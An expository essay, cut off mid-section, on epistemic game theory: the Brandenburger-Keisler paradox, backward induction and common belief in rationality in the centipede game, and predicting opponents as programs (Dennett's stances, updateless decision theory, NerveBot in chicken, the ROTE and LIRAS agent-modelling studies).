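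To turn the paradox into a theorem, Brandenburger and Keisler specified a language, a set of statements that the players can use to think about each other. A model is complete for a language if, whenever a statement in the language about one player is true in at least one of that player's states, the other player has a state in which they assume it. A statement that fails this condition is called a hole.

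If the language could pick out every set of states, counting alone would rule out a complete model, because there are more sets than states. But an ordinary language has only as many statements as there are whole numbers, so a model can have at least as many states as statements. The theorem shows that even then, no belief model is complete for its own first-order language, which consists of the statements we can build from the relations Pᵃ and Pᵇ (and any others in the model) with "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some".

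The proof also locates the hole. Every model has one at one of these statements:

- a statement that is always true
- Bob rules out nothing
- Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing
- Bob believes that Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing
- Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong
- Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong

If there is no hole at the first four statements, Ann has a state in which D is true. To avoid a hole at D, Bob needs a state that assumes D. Ann then needs a state that assumes that Bob assumes D. She also believes whatever she assumes, so the paradox rules out this state.

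### Why the results do not conflict

The universal type space contains every coherent hierarchy of probabilities, yet every belief model has a hole. These results are compatible because Mertens and Zamir require a type for every probability distribution, whereas Brandenburger and Keisler require a state whose strongest belief is exactly D.

We can compare them directly if we take the states a type considers possible to be the smallest closed set to which it gives probability 1. (A closed set includes every state that its members get arbitrarily close to.) A type can then assume a statement only if the states where it is true form a closed set. If D were such a statement, Ann would have a type that believes that Bob assumes D, which Brandenburger and Keisler's argument rules out. D is therefore still a hole in the universal space, even though the space contains all the probability distributions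 it should.

Brandenburger and Keisler also constructed complete models for restricted languages. If the players can use "and", "or", "every", "some", "believes" and "assumes", but not "not", a complete model exists whenever each player has a finite or countable set of strategies. In these models, each statement without negation is true on a closed set of states, and for each nonempty closed set, there is a state in which a player assumes it. Ann and Bob can say that Ann considers possible a Bob whose assumption is right, but they can't say D, that she doesn't.

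Heifetz and Samet showed that no knowledge space is large enough to include all the others. Their result compares different models, whereas a hole in Brandenburger and Keisler's sense is a gap between two players in the same model.

### Which ingredients cause the contradiction?

Brandenburger and Keisler showed that the problem disappears if the players only have to be able to *believe* each statement. For each state of Bob, we can give Ann a type that is certain of that state and therefore believes everything true in it. The problem also disappears if only one player, say Ann, has to be able to assume everything about the other, because we can give her one type for each nonempty set of Bob's states.

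Holliday and Pacuit argue that we can't avoid the paradox by denying that people have a strongest belief, because it also works with "the strangest proposition that Bob believes". The description only has to pick out one particular belief of Bob's.

*From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (Abramsky and Zvesper, 2010) reduces the two-player paradox to a one-player argument. It links state x of Ann to state x′ of Ann if, in x, she considers it possible that Bob considers x′ possible. D is the property of not being linked to itself, much as Russell's paradox concerns the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. If Ann could believe that Bob assumes any given property of her states, then for each property she would have a state that has the property exactly when it is linked to itself. For D, that state would be unlinked to itself exactly when it is linked to itself, which is a contradiction.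 The same argument works for a chain of any length in which each person has beliefs about the next person's beliefs.

The analysis also shows why languages without negation avoid the contradiction. The argument produces a statement whose truth value stays the same under a given logical operation. Such a statement can exist for other operations, but not for negation, which always changes true to false and false to true.

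One could also change the logic. *Some non-classical approaches to the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox* (Baskent 2015) solves the paradox with models that use either paraconsistent logic, which tolerates some contradictions, or a set theory in which sets can contain themselves. This seems a major concession if the aim is to find out whether ordinary rational beliefs are consistent. By contrast, *Understanding the Brandenburger-Keisler paradox* (Pacuit 2007) derives the impossibility as a theorem of a richer modal logic (a logic of belief and possibility).

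Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, compared the paradox with G. E. Moore's sentence "It is raining but I don't believe it". The sentence may be true, but a person can't believe it if her beliefs are consistent and, whenever she believes something, she also believes that she believes it. Yamada found that consistency alone prevents Ann from believing that Bob assumes D, even though he may in fact assume it.

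### What a hole costs the players

Brandenburger and Keisler point out that game theorists use first-order logic to describe players, and that it would be odd to deny players the use of it. If players can use it, they can think about some statements that they can't assume.

Rational play can still be consistent. The finite models used to prove common belief in rationality consistent all leave out some beliefs, yet every type in them has consistent beliefs and chooses a best reply. Ann can also still plan without the missing belief, because her best reply depends on the probabilities she gives to Bob's actions, and the universal type space has a type for every such set of probabilities.

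Missing beliefs matter more to theorists who want to know what rationality implies in general, because a model with too few beliefs can make a reasonable action look irrational. Suppose every type of Holmes in a model thinks that Moriarty will go to Dover with probability 0.9. Then no rational Holmes in that model goes to Dover, although going there is rationalizable. Friedenberg and Keisler (2020) explain that theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that the model contains all possible beliefs. Some analyses of games in which players move in turn also depend on this assumption, and they guarantee it with topological conditions that limit what the players can express.

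Brandenburger and Keisler asked whether there is a more natural limit. They wanted a logic that has a complete model for every game, can express rationality and belief in rationality, and can be used to derive the familiar solutions of games. Their language without negation meets the first requirement when the strategy sets are finite or countable, but they left open whether any logic meets all three.

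In finite games, every rationalizable strategy is compatible with common belief in rationality, but this is harder to prove when players have infinitely many strategies. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (2025) derives a general version of the result from the Axiom of Real Determinacy. This axiom contradicts the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians accept.

*Strategic Type Spaces* (2026) avoids much of the complexity by recording which actions remain rationalizable for a type after each round of reasoning, rather than the beliefs themselves. If there are finitely many actions and facts, only finitely many records are possible after any given number of rounds. The paper gives step-by-step conditions for a record to be possible and proves that each record meeting them is produced by some type in Harsanyi's sense. A finite model is enough to produce any such record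 that covers a finite number of rounds.

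## Does common belief in rationality survive when players move in turn?

The proof that common belief in rationality is consistent covers only finite games in which the players all move once, at the same time. When players move in turn, one can see an opponent make a move that this belief rules out, and must then decide what to believe instead. Game theorists mostly study the problem in the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981.

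### Backward induction

*The Power of Paradox* (Brandenburger, 2001) describes the game using coins. Ann has a stack of $2 and a stack of $1 in front of her. She can take the larger stack, which ends the game and leaves Bob the smaller one, or pass both stacks to him. An umpire adds $2 after every pass. In a short version, Ann moves, then Bob, then Ann again.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
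|---|---|---|
| Ann takes at her first move | $2 | $1 |
| Ann passes, Bob takes | $1 | $4 |
| Both pass, Ann takes at her second move | $4 | $3 |
| Nobody takes | $3 | $6 |

Backward induction solves a game by starting with the last move and working back to the first:

1. At her second move, Ann gets $4 by taking and $3 by passing, so she takes.
2. Bob therefore expects $3 if he passes. He can get $4 by taking, so he takes.
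3. Ann therefore expects $1 if she passes at her first move. She can get $2 by taking, so she takes.

The game ends at once, although Ann and Bob would have got $4 and $3 if each had passed once. The argument also works for longer games, so Ann would take her $2 even if the stacks could grow to thousands of dollars.

The trouble is in step 2, which assumes that Bob still thinks Ann is rational when his turn comes. He gets a turn only if she has passed, and according to step 3 a rational Ann never passes. If he concludes that she is someone who always passes, he should pass too and collect $6.

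Even a moderate doubt that the other player will stop can make passing rational. If Bob thinks Ann will pass again with probability p, he expects 6p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 3p dollars from passing, which is more than the $4 he gets by stopping if p is above 1/3. If Ann thinks there is more than a 1/3 chance that Bob will pass, she expects more from passing than the $2 she gets by stopping, so she should pass even if she is perfectly rational.

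Varoufakis (1993), in *Modern and Postmodern Challenges to Game Theory*, describes a three-move game in which much smaller doubts are enough. The first player can stop and get 1, or continue and hope for 50. Her opponent will continue if he thinks there is more than a 1/11 chance that she is irrational. She should continue if she thinks there is more than a 1/50 chance of making him that doubtful, even though he may realise that she is rational.

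### Does the assumption undermine itself?

In the late 1980s, several authors argued that common knowledge of rationality causes problems in games where players move in turn. Ken Binmore questioned backward induction in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987). He later said his claim was that rational players would not necessarily stick to their backward-induction strategies after someone had left the predicted path.

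Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden made a related point in 1989 about two players who repeat the prisoner's dilemma a known number of times. Both will defect in the last round, so neither can gain by cooperating in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Beckmann (2005) summarises their worry in *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation*. If common knowledge of rationality makes constant defection a logical necessity, it is hard to picture a player considering cooperation. But she has to consider it, because defecting is rational only if cooperating would turn out worse.

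Cristina Bicchieri argued in 1989 that common knowledge of rationality can make the theory of a game inconsistent, and the coin game shows how. Backward induction in that game requires only that Bob believes Ann is rational, and that Ann believes both that Bob is rational and that he believes she is. If Ann passes, Bob can suppose that she is rational but doubts his rationality. He then still expects her to take the $4 at her second move, so he takes his own $4. But if rationality is common knowledge, Bob knows that Ann has no such doubts, and he can't explain her pass. Bicchieri's *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* argues that the backward-induction solution doesn't require common knowledge of rationality.

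Philip Reny proved in 1992 and 1993 that many games have points at which the players can't have common belief in rationality. Bob's move in the coin game is one such point. If he still had this belief after Ann passed, he would have to think that she was rational and had expected him to take, but a rational player who expected that would not have passed.

So common belief in rationality can't survive every possible move. The players may still be able to start with it, because if Ann takes her $2 at once, Bob never sees anything that contradicts his beliefs.

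### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1995) proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* that players who have common knowledge of rationality at the start of a game reach the backward-induction outcome. The theorem covers finite games in which players move one at a time and see every earlier move. Capretta verified it with the proof checker Coq in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*, so the disagreement is about the theorem's assumptions.

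Aumann's players know something only if they are certain of it and it is true. They also have what he calls substantive rationality, meaning that each player's plan must be rational at every point where she might have to move, including points she knows the game won't reach. Bob must therefore plan rationally for a pass he knows Ann won't make. Much of the criticism, including a 1996 reply by Binmore, focused on this requirement.

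In *On the Centipede Game* (1998), Aumann showed that centipede games need no stronger assumption than common knowledge that the players choose rationally whenever they actually get to move. He asked how far the game could go under that assumption. In the coin game, Ann never passes at her second move, because that would be irrational.

- Suppose the game could get as far as Ann's second move. Bob would have passed knowing that Ann would take next, which gets him $3 instead of $4.
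- Suppose it could get only as far as Bob's move. Ann would have passed knowing that Bob would take next, which gets her $1 instead of $2.

Both cases contradict the assumption, so the game ends at Ann's first move. This proof does not depend on what Bob would think after a pass that can't happen. Aumann pointed out that the weaker assumption does not lead to backward induction in games generally.

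The proof also depends on knowledge being infallible. If "believe" only means "assign probability 1 to", Ann can pass even though both players have common belief in rationality. Brandenburger gives an example:

- Bob is certain that Ann will take at once, because he thinks she expects him to take. He therefore expects $1 whatever he plans to do, so planning to pass is as good a reply as any.
- Ann is certain that Bob plans to pass. She passes, intending to take the $4 at her second move.

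Each player makes a best reply and expects the other to do so. But Ann knows that her pass will prove Bob wrong, and she is relying on a plan that he could adopt only because he thought he would never have to carry it out. She can't use ordinary probability theory to predict what he will believe when he sees the pass, because it has no rule for updating on an event with probability 0. Elchanan Ben-Porath also studied players who are initially certain of each other's rationality, and Asheim (1999) notes that Ben-Porath and Aumann reached opposite conclusions about backward induction.

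### If this point were reached

At a conference in 1998, Aumann and Robert Stalnaker discussed the problem at length. Aumann stated the theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies the backward-induction solution, and Stalnaker the theorem that it does not. Joseph Halpern, who describes the exchange in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, published a model in 2001 in which both theorems are true, because the two men had different ideas of what it means for a player to be rational "if this point were reached".

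We can see the difference in a game where Ann and Bob want the same outcome.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at her first move | 2 | 2 |
| Ann continues, Bob stops | 1 | 1 |
| Both continue, Ann stops at her second move | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 3 |

By backward induction, nobody stops and both players get 3. But suppose Ann plans to stop at her first move, although she would continue if she reached her second. Bob plans to stop if he gets a turn. Both plans are common knowledge. Ann is right to stop, because she knows continuing would get her only 1. Is Bob's plan rational?

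Aumann judges Bob's plan by what Bob knows before the game. Bob knows that Ann would continue at her second move, so he should plan to continue too and get 3. His plan to stop is therefore irrational, so the example doesn't contradict Aumann's theorem.

Stalnaker judges it by what Bob would believe if Ann had continued. Bob would be surprised, and he might worry that she would do something else he didn't expect, such as stopping at her second move and leaving them both with 0. He could then reasonably stop and make sure of 1. On this reading, the players have common knowledge that they are both rational, but they get only 2 each.

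Halpern showed that common knowledge of rationality in Stalnaker's sense also leads to backward induction under one extra condition. When a player learns that the game has reached some point, he must not start to think possible any later moves that he had already ruled out. Bob violates this condition because he begins to think that Ann might stop at her second move.

Whether Bob should obey it depends on how he interprets Ann's surprising move. Selten's 1975 theory of games allows for a tiny chance of a slip at every move. The slips are independent, so one slip is no reason to expect another. Beckmann reports that Binmore instead treated errors as correlated and proposed studying players as Turing machines. If a faulty program produced Ann's first move, Bob has good reason to worry that her next move will also be a mistake.

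A more charitable explanation is that Ann continued, giving up a certain 2, because she hopes to get 3. Bob should then expect her to continue again. Beckmann prefers Stalnaker's framework to Aumann's, but questions whether the beliefs in Stalnaker's counterexample are plausible.

### Believing in rationality for as long as possible

In *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) turned the charitable explanation into a general rule. A player strongly believes something if she believes it from the start and keeps believing it until she sees moves incompatible with it. They assumed that the players are rational, strongly believe that the others are rational, strongly believe that the others are rational and have this strong belief, and so on.

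In the coin game, a pass doesn't prove that Ann is irrational, because passing is rational if she expects Bob to pass too. Bob therefore still believes that she is rational. He expects her to take at her second move, so he takes the $4. Ann can work this out in advance, so she takes her $2 at the start.

If she passes anyway, Bob can't believe both that she is rational and that she expected him to reason this way. He keeps the first belief and gives up the second. Her pass destroys common belief in rationality, but Bob still believes that she is rational, which is enough for him to know what to do.

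The rule works only if Bob can find a belief that would make Ann's move rational. Suppose that in the second game, every type of Ann in the model is certain that Bob will stop. Continuing is then irrational for all of them, so once Ann has continued, Bob can't use the belief that she is rational to predict her next move. He may stop, and if she expects this, she stops first and they get 2 each. If we add a type of Ann who expects Bob to continue, he can explain her move and predict that she will continue again. He therefore continues, she expects him to, and they get 3 each.

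Battigalli and Siniscalchi used a complete model, which contains every type they might need, and proved that the players always follow the backward-induction path if the game has no ties. Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012), in *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, worked out what players may do when the model omits some types. Neither result implies that people must revise their beliefs in this charitable way. Bob may treat every surprising move as a slip and still make a best reply to what he believes.

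### What happens when people play

In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) had students play versions with four or six moves, with a new partner each time. The two stacks of money started at 40 and 10 cents and doubled after every pass, and some games had stakes four times as high. The first player took the money at once in only 37 of 662 games, and both players passed every time in 23.

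These results don't show that common belief in rationality is inconsistent, because a set of beliefs can be consistent even if nobody holds them. Nor do they show that the students were irrational. In the four-move game with low stakes, a player at the last move could take $3.20, or pass and get $1.60 while her partner got $6.40. About a quarter of the players who got that far passed. The player who moved just before could take $1.60, or pass and expect about 0.25 × $6.40 + 0.75 × $0.80 = $2.20, so passing was the better choice even for someone who cared only about money. McKelvey and Palfrey explained their data with a model in which about one player in twenty is an altruist who always passes, selfish players sometimes imitate the altruists, and everybody makes some mistakes.

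Ann might pass even if she and Bob are both rational and believe each other to be rational. In another of Brandenburger's examples, she believes Bob thinks there is a 50% chance that she will pass again. He would then expect $4.50 from passing and $4 from taking, so she expects him to pass. She passes so that she can take the $4 at her second move. In this example, Ann does not believe that Bob believes she is rational.

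Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field Centipedes*, had tournament chess players, who might expect more of each other, play a six-move centipede game. Of those who moved first, 69% stopped at once, including every grandmaster among them. In a laboratory experiment, students stopped at once in 3% of games against other students, but in 30% of games against chess players. This suggests that the students' expectations of their opponents mattered, as well as their own ability to reason.

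Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011), in *Checkmate*, also tested chess players at tournaments, but fewer than 4% of their first movers stopped at once. The same chess players also played a race game, in which two players take turns adding a number to a running total and whoever reaches 100 wins. If they may add any number from 1 to 10, a player who brings the total to 89 is sure to win, because her opponent can't reach 100 and she can on her next turn. The same reasoning applies to 78, 67 and so on down to 1, in steps of 11, so the first player should start with 1.

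Many of the chess players solved such races, but those who did well were not systematically more likely to stop early in the centipede game. Failure to work backwards therefore can't fully explain why players pass. A player who reaches one of the winning totals in the race can force a win whatever she thinks of her opponent, but whether she should stop in the centipede game depends on what she expects him to do if she passes.

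## What changes when an opponent is described by its program and not by its goals?

When Ann passes in the coin game, she has to predict how Bob will respond to a move he didn't expect. Knowing that he wants money isn't enough, because he might take his $4 or pass in the hope of $6. But if Ann knows that Bob follows the one-line program "If you get a turn, pass," she doesn't have to work out what he would believe after a surprise. The program specifies his response to her pass, however unlikely that pass was. She passes, he passes, and she takes $4. Bob could have taken $4 himself, so passing was a mistake, and Ann could foresee it only because she knew his program.

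### Three ways to predict a chess computer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move:

- From the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of physics to the machine's parts. This is hopelessly slow for predicting chess moves, but it is how we know that the computer won't reply if it isn't plugged in.
- From the *design stance*, we follow the instructions in the computer's program.
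- From the *intentional stance*, we ask what goals and information the computer has, and assume that it will make the most rational move.

Dennett called describing an opponent by its program the design stance, and describing it by its goals the intentional stance. He thought the choice between them was practical. By 1971, the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent did better to ask what a good player would do. He added that anyone could refuse to think of the computer this way, but would have to accept losing to it.

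We usually take the intentional stance towards people too. If an acquaintance does something odd, we first suppose that he hasn't heard some piece of news, or that he wants something we didn't know about. We stop predicting him from his reasons and rely on patterns in his responses only if he stays unpredictable. Dennett's example is an asylum attendant whose patient compulsively resists every suggestion, so she can get him to eat by telling him not to.

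### From code to bounded rationality

Describing opponents as programs arguably leads to models of limited reasoners. To predict Col from his goals, Row has to solve his decision problem, and if his best reply depends on what she does, that problem includes predicting her. Dennett noted that his prediction of a computer's chess move might depend on whether the computer had information about his inability to see four moves ahead.

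A description by goals also starts by assuming perfect reasoning. Dennett argued that crediting something with beliefs is useless unless we suppose that it also believes whatever follows from them, because otherwise we couldn't rule out its doing something utterly stupid, and so couldn't predict it. A theorist can soften this assumption by adding random mistakes, but Row could then predict only how often Col will go wrong, and not when, as she could from his program.

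To predict Col from his program, Row only has to find out what the program outputs. If a chess program has a fault that makes it give away its queen in a certain position, anyone who runs it on that position will see it make that mistake. The prediction is exact as long as Col uses this program and his computer doesn't break down.

But running the program may take too long, in which case Row has to rely on a partial reading. In the AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan recalls a prisoner's dilemma tournament between programs that could read each other. Many entries searched the opponent's text for a string that meant "I will cooperate with you". Filan doubted that this quite made sense, but thought such tricks could be better than nothing for a program with little computing time.

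Every program is finite, so a set of possible programs is a set of limited reasoners, but a limited reasoner can still play some games perfectly. A finite program can do so in the coin game, and a short one could in principle find the best move in chess by searching every continuation, given enough time. No program can find a best reply to every other program, but we can't infer from this how well a particular program plays a particular game. Describing Col by his program therefore removes the assumption that he reasons perfectly without showing that he reasons badly, and Row has to find out what his limits are.

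Finally, the endless regress becomes a question about whether a computation finishes. If Holmes and Moriarty are programs that simulate each other in full, neither ever reaches a decision, but this isn't a paradox. Holmes is still computing when the train leaves Canterbury, so he ends up in Dover. Because of the halting problem, we can't always tell in advance which pairs of programs will get stuck. But any given pair either gets stuck or doesn't, and a programmer can try to write programs that avoid the loop.

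### An agent that knows it is a program

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, applied the same description to the agent making the decision. It introduced what became known as updateless decision theory. The agent is a program S, which receives an input X (its memories and observations) and returns an output Y. The world is another program, which runs S as one of its parts. For each possible Y, S works out how the world program would run if S returned Y on input X. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility.

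Dai illustrated this with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Somebody tosses a coin. If it lands heads, S has to decide whether to hand over $100. If it lands tails, a predictor pays S $10,000, but only if it predicts that S would have paid on heads. In the world program, the predictor is code that takes S as an input, so S can inspect that code to see how accurate the predictor is. If the predictor is always right, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average. S therefore pays when the coin lands heads, although by then it can only lose money. The theory is "updateless" because S doesn't discard the tails branch after seeing heads.

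S doesn't use the predictor's goals. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, written in 2010 by another LessWrong user, AlephNeil, explained that the theory regards all other players as "robots". We predict them from their source code alone, without putting ourselves in their place and asking what would be rational given their goals. AlephNeil called this the "Physical Stance", though in Dennett's terms it is the design stance. The word "robot" meant any agent, however intelligent, whose algorithm we are given, so that we don't need a decision theory to predict it.

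This works less well if the other player's program responds to ours, because its output depends on a choice we haven't made yet. AlephNeil acknowledged that the theory offered little for games between several players with their own utility functions. In the comments, Dai clarified that S knows its own code and is supposed to take account of other programs that are logically related to it. If S plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, both must return the same output. S therefore chooses between a payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, so it cooperates.

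Such links are often hard to detect. Dai assumed that S has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for estimating the consequences of its outputs, but he didn't know how to write one. S has to estimate because it can't work out everything that follows from the code it reads, so the predictor is a limited reasoner too.

### The driver who cannot swerve

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight.

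| | Col swerves | Col drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Row drives straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If Row knows only Col's utilities, she can't tell what he will do, because the game has three equilibria. In one, she swerves and he drives straight. In another, he swerves and she drives straight. In the third, each drives straight with probability 1/10. Swerving then has an expected utility of −0.1, and so does driving straight, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1.

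Now suppose each driver is a program and Row's program can read Col's before it acts. Col's program has a single instruction, to drive straight. *modal chicken*, a LessWrong post about chicken between formally defined programs, calls a program that never swerves NerveBot. Row's program finds that driving straight would get −10 and swerving −1, so it swerves. Col gets 1, the best result in the game, even though its program can't read, predict or reason.

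Col wins only because Row can read his program. If she couldn't, and thought he would almost certainly swerve, she would drive straight and they would crash.

### Does reading code reward stubbornness?

A programmer who expects to meet readers like Row therefore has a reason to write a NerveBot. Demski discusses a more sophisticated version of this problem in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*. An updateless agent can bully an opponent who responds to its plan, because it chooses that plan without waiting to see what the opponent does. But when two updateless agents meet, each tries to commit first, so each has less time to choose a complete plan, which is harder than choosing one action. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

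One commenter replied that an updateless agent needn't give in to deliberate stubbornness. It could swerve for a driver who was always going to drive straight, but crash into a reasonable driver who had made himself stubborn to exploit it, so anyone who foresaw the crash would have no reason to become stubborn.

Dai answered that nobody knows how to build such an agent in general. Even after proving that the opponent will drive straight, the agent would have to choose as if its own decision could still affect this. The commenter then proposed a formula for the agent. Dai asked what a human should do in a game of chicken against this agent if it had enough computing power to simulate the human's decision. Dai said he would drive straight, because the agent would foresee this and swerve. The commenter agreed that it would swerve.

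Another commenter thought that no player is best in general, because the best player depends on which others exist. For example, suppose a share s of drivers are NerveBots and the rest are readers, who swerve for NerveBots and for each other. Against a random opponent, a NerveBot's expected payoff is (1 − s) − 10s = 1 − 11s, and a reader's is −s. NerveBots do better only while they make up less than a tenth of the population. Above that share, they lose more by crashing into each other than they gain when readers swerve.

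Players can be tempted to commit whether or not they are described as programs. In a game of Chicken, a human driver can commit to going straight by throwing his steering wheel out of the window, provided the other driver sees him do it. Commitment helps the program and the driver for the same reason, which is that the opponent makes the best reply to whatever she sees.

### Inferring a hidden program

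Usually players can't read each other's code, and this affects what programs people should write. In the comments on his 2009 post, Dai imagined two people who each build an AI to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, with both AIs' code hidden. He thought both people should make their AIs defect. Others objected that the two choices are not independent, since both people are trying to solve the same problem. Dai then imagined a person with a brain injury that makes him defect without affecting his ability to build AIs. If everyone else cooperated, he would take their money. One commenter replied that the injured man would just be lucky, and that anyone who copied him on purpose would be choosing to defect.

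A player who can't read an opponent's program has to infer it from behaviour, but several programs may fit the same record. A driver who has gone straight in ten races may be a NerveBot, or he may swerve whenever he knows the other driver won't. Row should swerve against a NerveBot, but she can beat the second kind of driver by showing him that she is committed to driving straight.

ROTE, the method introduced in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, handles this uncertainty by weighing many candidate programs at once:

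1. A language model reads a record of what an agent observed and did, and writes about 30 short Python programs that might explain it.
2. ROTE gives each program a starting weight, based on how probable the language model considers its text.
3. It multiplies the weight by 1 − ε for each recorded action that the program predicts correctly, and by ε/(n − 1) for each one it gets wrong. Here n is the number of possible actions and ε is a small allowance for random behaviour.
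4. It replaces programs that fit badly, runs the others on the current situation, and predicts the action with the most weight behind it.

Suppose there are six possible actions and ε is 0.1. A correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9, and a wrong one by 0.02. If two programs start with equal weights and one makes two more mistakes than the other, its weight ends up 1/2,025 of the other's.

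Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on ten scripted agents that move around a grid with walls and coloured blocks. Some follow simple rules, such as walking left until they hit a wall and then right until they hit another. Others plan ahead, such as one that finds the shortest path to a green block, picks up the block and carries it towards a corner. The researchers also asked ten people to act out the same behaviours without seeing the scripts, and 25 people to predict what these players would do next. A further test used Partnr, a household simulator in which agents run by language models do chores such as tidying up toys.

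One rival method, AutoToM, uses a language model to suggest an agent's beliefs and goals, then works out which action would fit them. Another just asks a language model for the next action. The table gives the share of actions each method predicted correctly, using whichever of three small language models gave it the best results. The last row gives the accuracy of random guessing among six possible actions on the grid and 19 in the household.

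| Method | Scripted agents | People | Household agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52% | 33% | 54% |
| Asking a language model | 34% | 18% | 33% |
| Inferring goals (AutoToM) | 20% | 16% | 5% |
| Random guessing | 17% | 17% | 5% |

AutoToM did little better than guessing. With two of the three language models it scored zero on every test, which suggests it produced no usable predictions with them. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether goals are a worse basis for prediction in general.

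Overall, ROTE predicted people's next actions about as well as other people did, although the human predictors had the advantage of having watched three earlier runs by the same player. ROTE did better with some repetitive behaviour, such as moving in an L shape. People did much better with a clockwise patrol and with players who had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

Jha and colleagues also forced ROTE to write every program as a rigid script, with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. This barely reduced accuracy for the scripted agents, which do work that way, but looser programs predicted people better. In the household, rigid scripts reduced accuracy from 54% to 44% with one language model. With another, accuracy rose from 44% to 51%, but that difference was within the margin of error.

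None of the agents or people in these experiments was trying to predict ROTE. Short programs can evidently capture much routine behaviour, but an opponent who knew that Row was using them could change his routine.

### When goals predict better

A good model of an opponent should also work in new situations. When Jha and colleagues moved the scripted agents to a different map, the programs ROTE had inferred on the original map still predicted the agents' behavior better than the rival methods did, though less well than before.

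Changing the rules is a harder test. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses mazes in which a player needs keys to open doors and reach a gem. In one version each door takes two keys, and in another a key opens only a door of a different colour. A program that takes the red key to the red door fails under the new rules. But if we know the player wants the blue gem, we can work out a new route for her.

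Ying and colleagues' system, LIRAS, uses a language model to write the game's rules and the player's possible goals as code. It then infers her goal from her moves, assuming that she tends to choose efficient ones. Its judgements about her goal matched people's more closely than those of much larger language models working alone, but the study did not measure how well LIRAS predicted her moves.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a test of whether an object's behaviour is better described by a fixed rule or by a goal. In the example, the object moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. A "device" chooses each move by a fixed rule, based on its last move and what is in front of it. An "agent" heads for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The test starts with even odds between the two descriptions, then uses Bayes' rule to update them based on how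 probable the observed moves are under each.

When the object ran in circles, the odds were over 200 million to 1 that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. Even when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, the odds were nearly 100,000 to 1 that it was an agent. A goal can therefore be the better description of an opponent who makes mistakes. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that this work covered only small grids.

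A complex opponent's program can take far longer to describe than its goal. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program whose neural network can play Go at a high level without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but we can state its goal, winning at Go, in a few words.

### Programs that pursue goals

Describing an opponent by its program does not always rule out describing it by its goals. Orseau and colleagues point out that any physical system can be described as either a device or an agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) works out what it means to treat even a simple system as if it had beliefs. Whenever the system receives new information, the beliefs we ascribe to it must change as Bayes' rule requires. According to *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the same system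 can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and it may be impossible in principle to distinguish agents from other systems.

We can also write goals into a program. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people's understanding of other minds resembles a programming language. The paper illustrates this with memo, a real programming language with built-in terms such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses". A programmer can combine these terms to model any number of people, including people who reason about each other.

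If a program pursues goals, reading it may bring back the regress. Suppose Col's program in chicken is "predict Row, then make the best reply". To work out what it does, Row has to work out what it predicts about her. But a program that is sure to finish must limit how long it spends on the prediction and specify what to do when time runs out. Suppose Col's program simulates Row's for one second and swerves if it has no answer by then. If Row's program takes two seconds to decide to drive straight, Col swerves and Row wins. If Col's program instead drives straight when time runs out, the two cars crash. Col's goals are the same in both cases, so Row can't tell from them whether Col will swerve.

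## Can one program always compute the best reply to another?

If Row has the text of Col's program, she can run it, see what he will do and make the best reply. This works against the program that always plays the opposite of her last coin, but it may not work if Col's program begins by running hers.

### Rational players as computing machines

Binmore said in 1987 that he could easily name at least ten rival definitions of equilibrium for games in which moves reveal information, each with serious arguments in its favour. He thought game theorists would not settle such disputes until they modelled how players think. In the second part of *Modeling Rational Players* (1988), he explored what it would mean to treat rational players as computing machines.

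A perfectly rational machine, given any opponent's design, would make the best reply to it. Binmore argued that no machine can do this, because it would have to predict every opponent while also playing against it. Playing makes prediction harder because the opponent's move may depend on the machine's own move. A machine outside the game could run both players' programs to find the result.

Dekel, discussing a later paper by Binmore, agreed that models of thinking would be useful but doubted that they would end the disputes. He argued that the assumption that people decide as machines do needs as much justification as any psychological assumption, and that a theorist could equally say that players prefer simple strategies. But the impossibility theorems require a weaker assumption, that some program could reproduce the player's choices, whatever goes on in the player's head.

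### Beating a predictor at matching pennies

Suppose each player's program receives the text of both programs and then lays heads or tails. Somebody sells Row a program that supposedly always finishes and always matches Col's coin. Col can defeat it with a program that we can call Contrary:

1. Run Row's program on the two texts.
2. Lay the other side of the coin.

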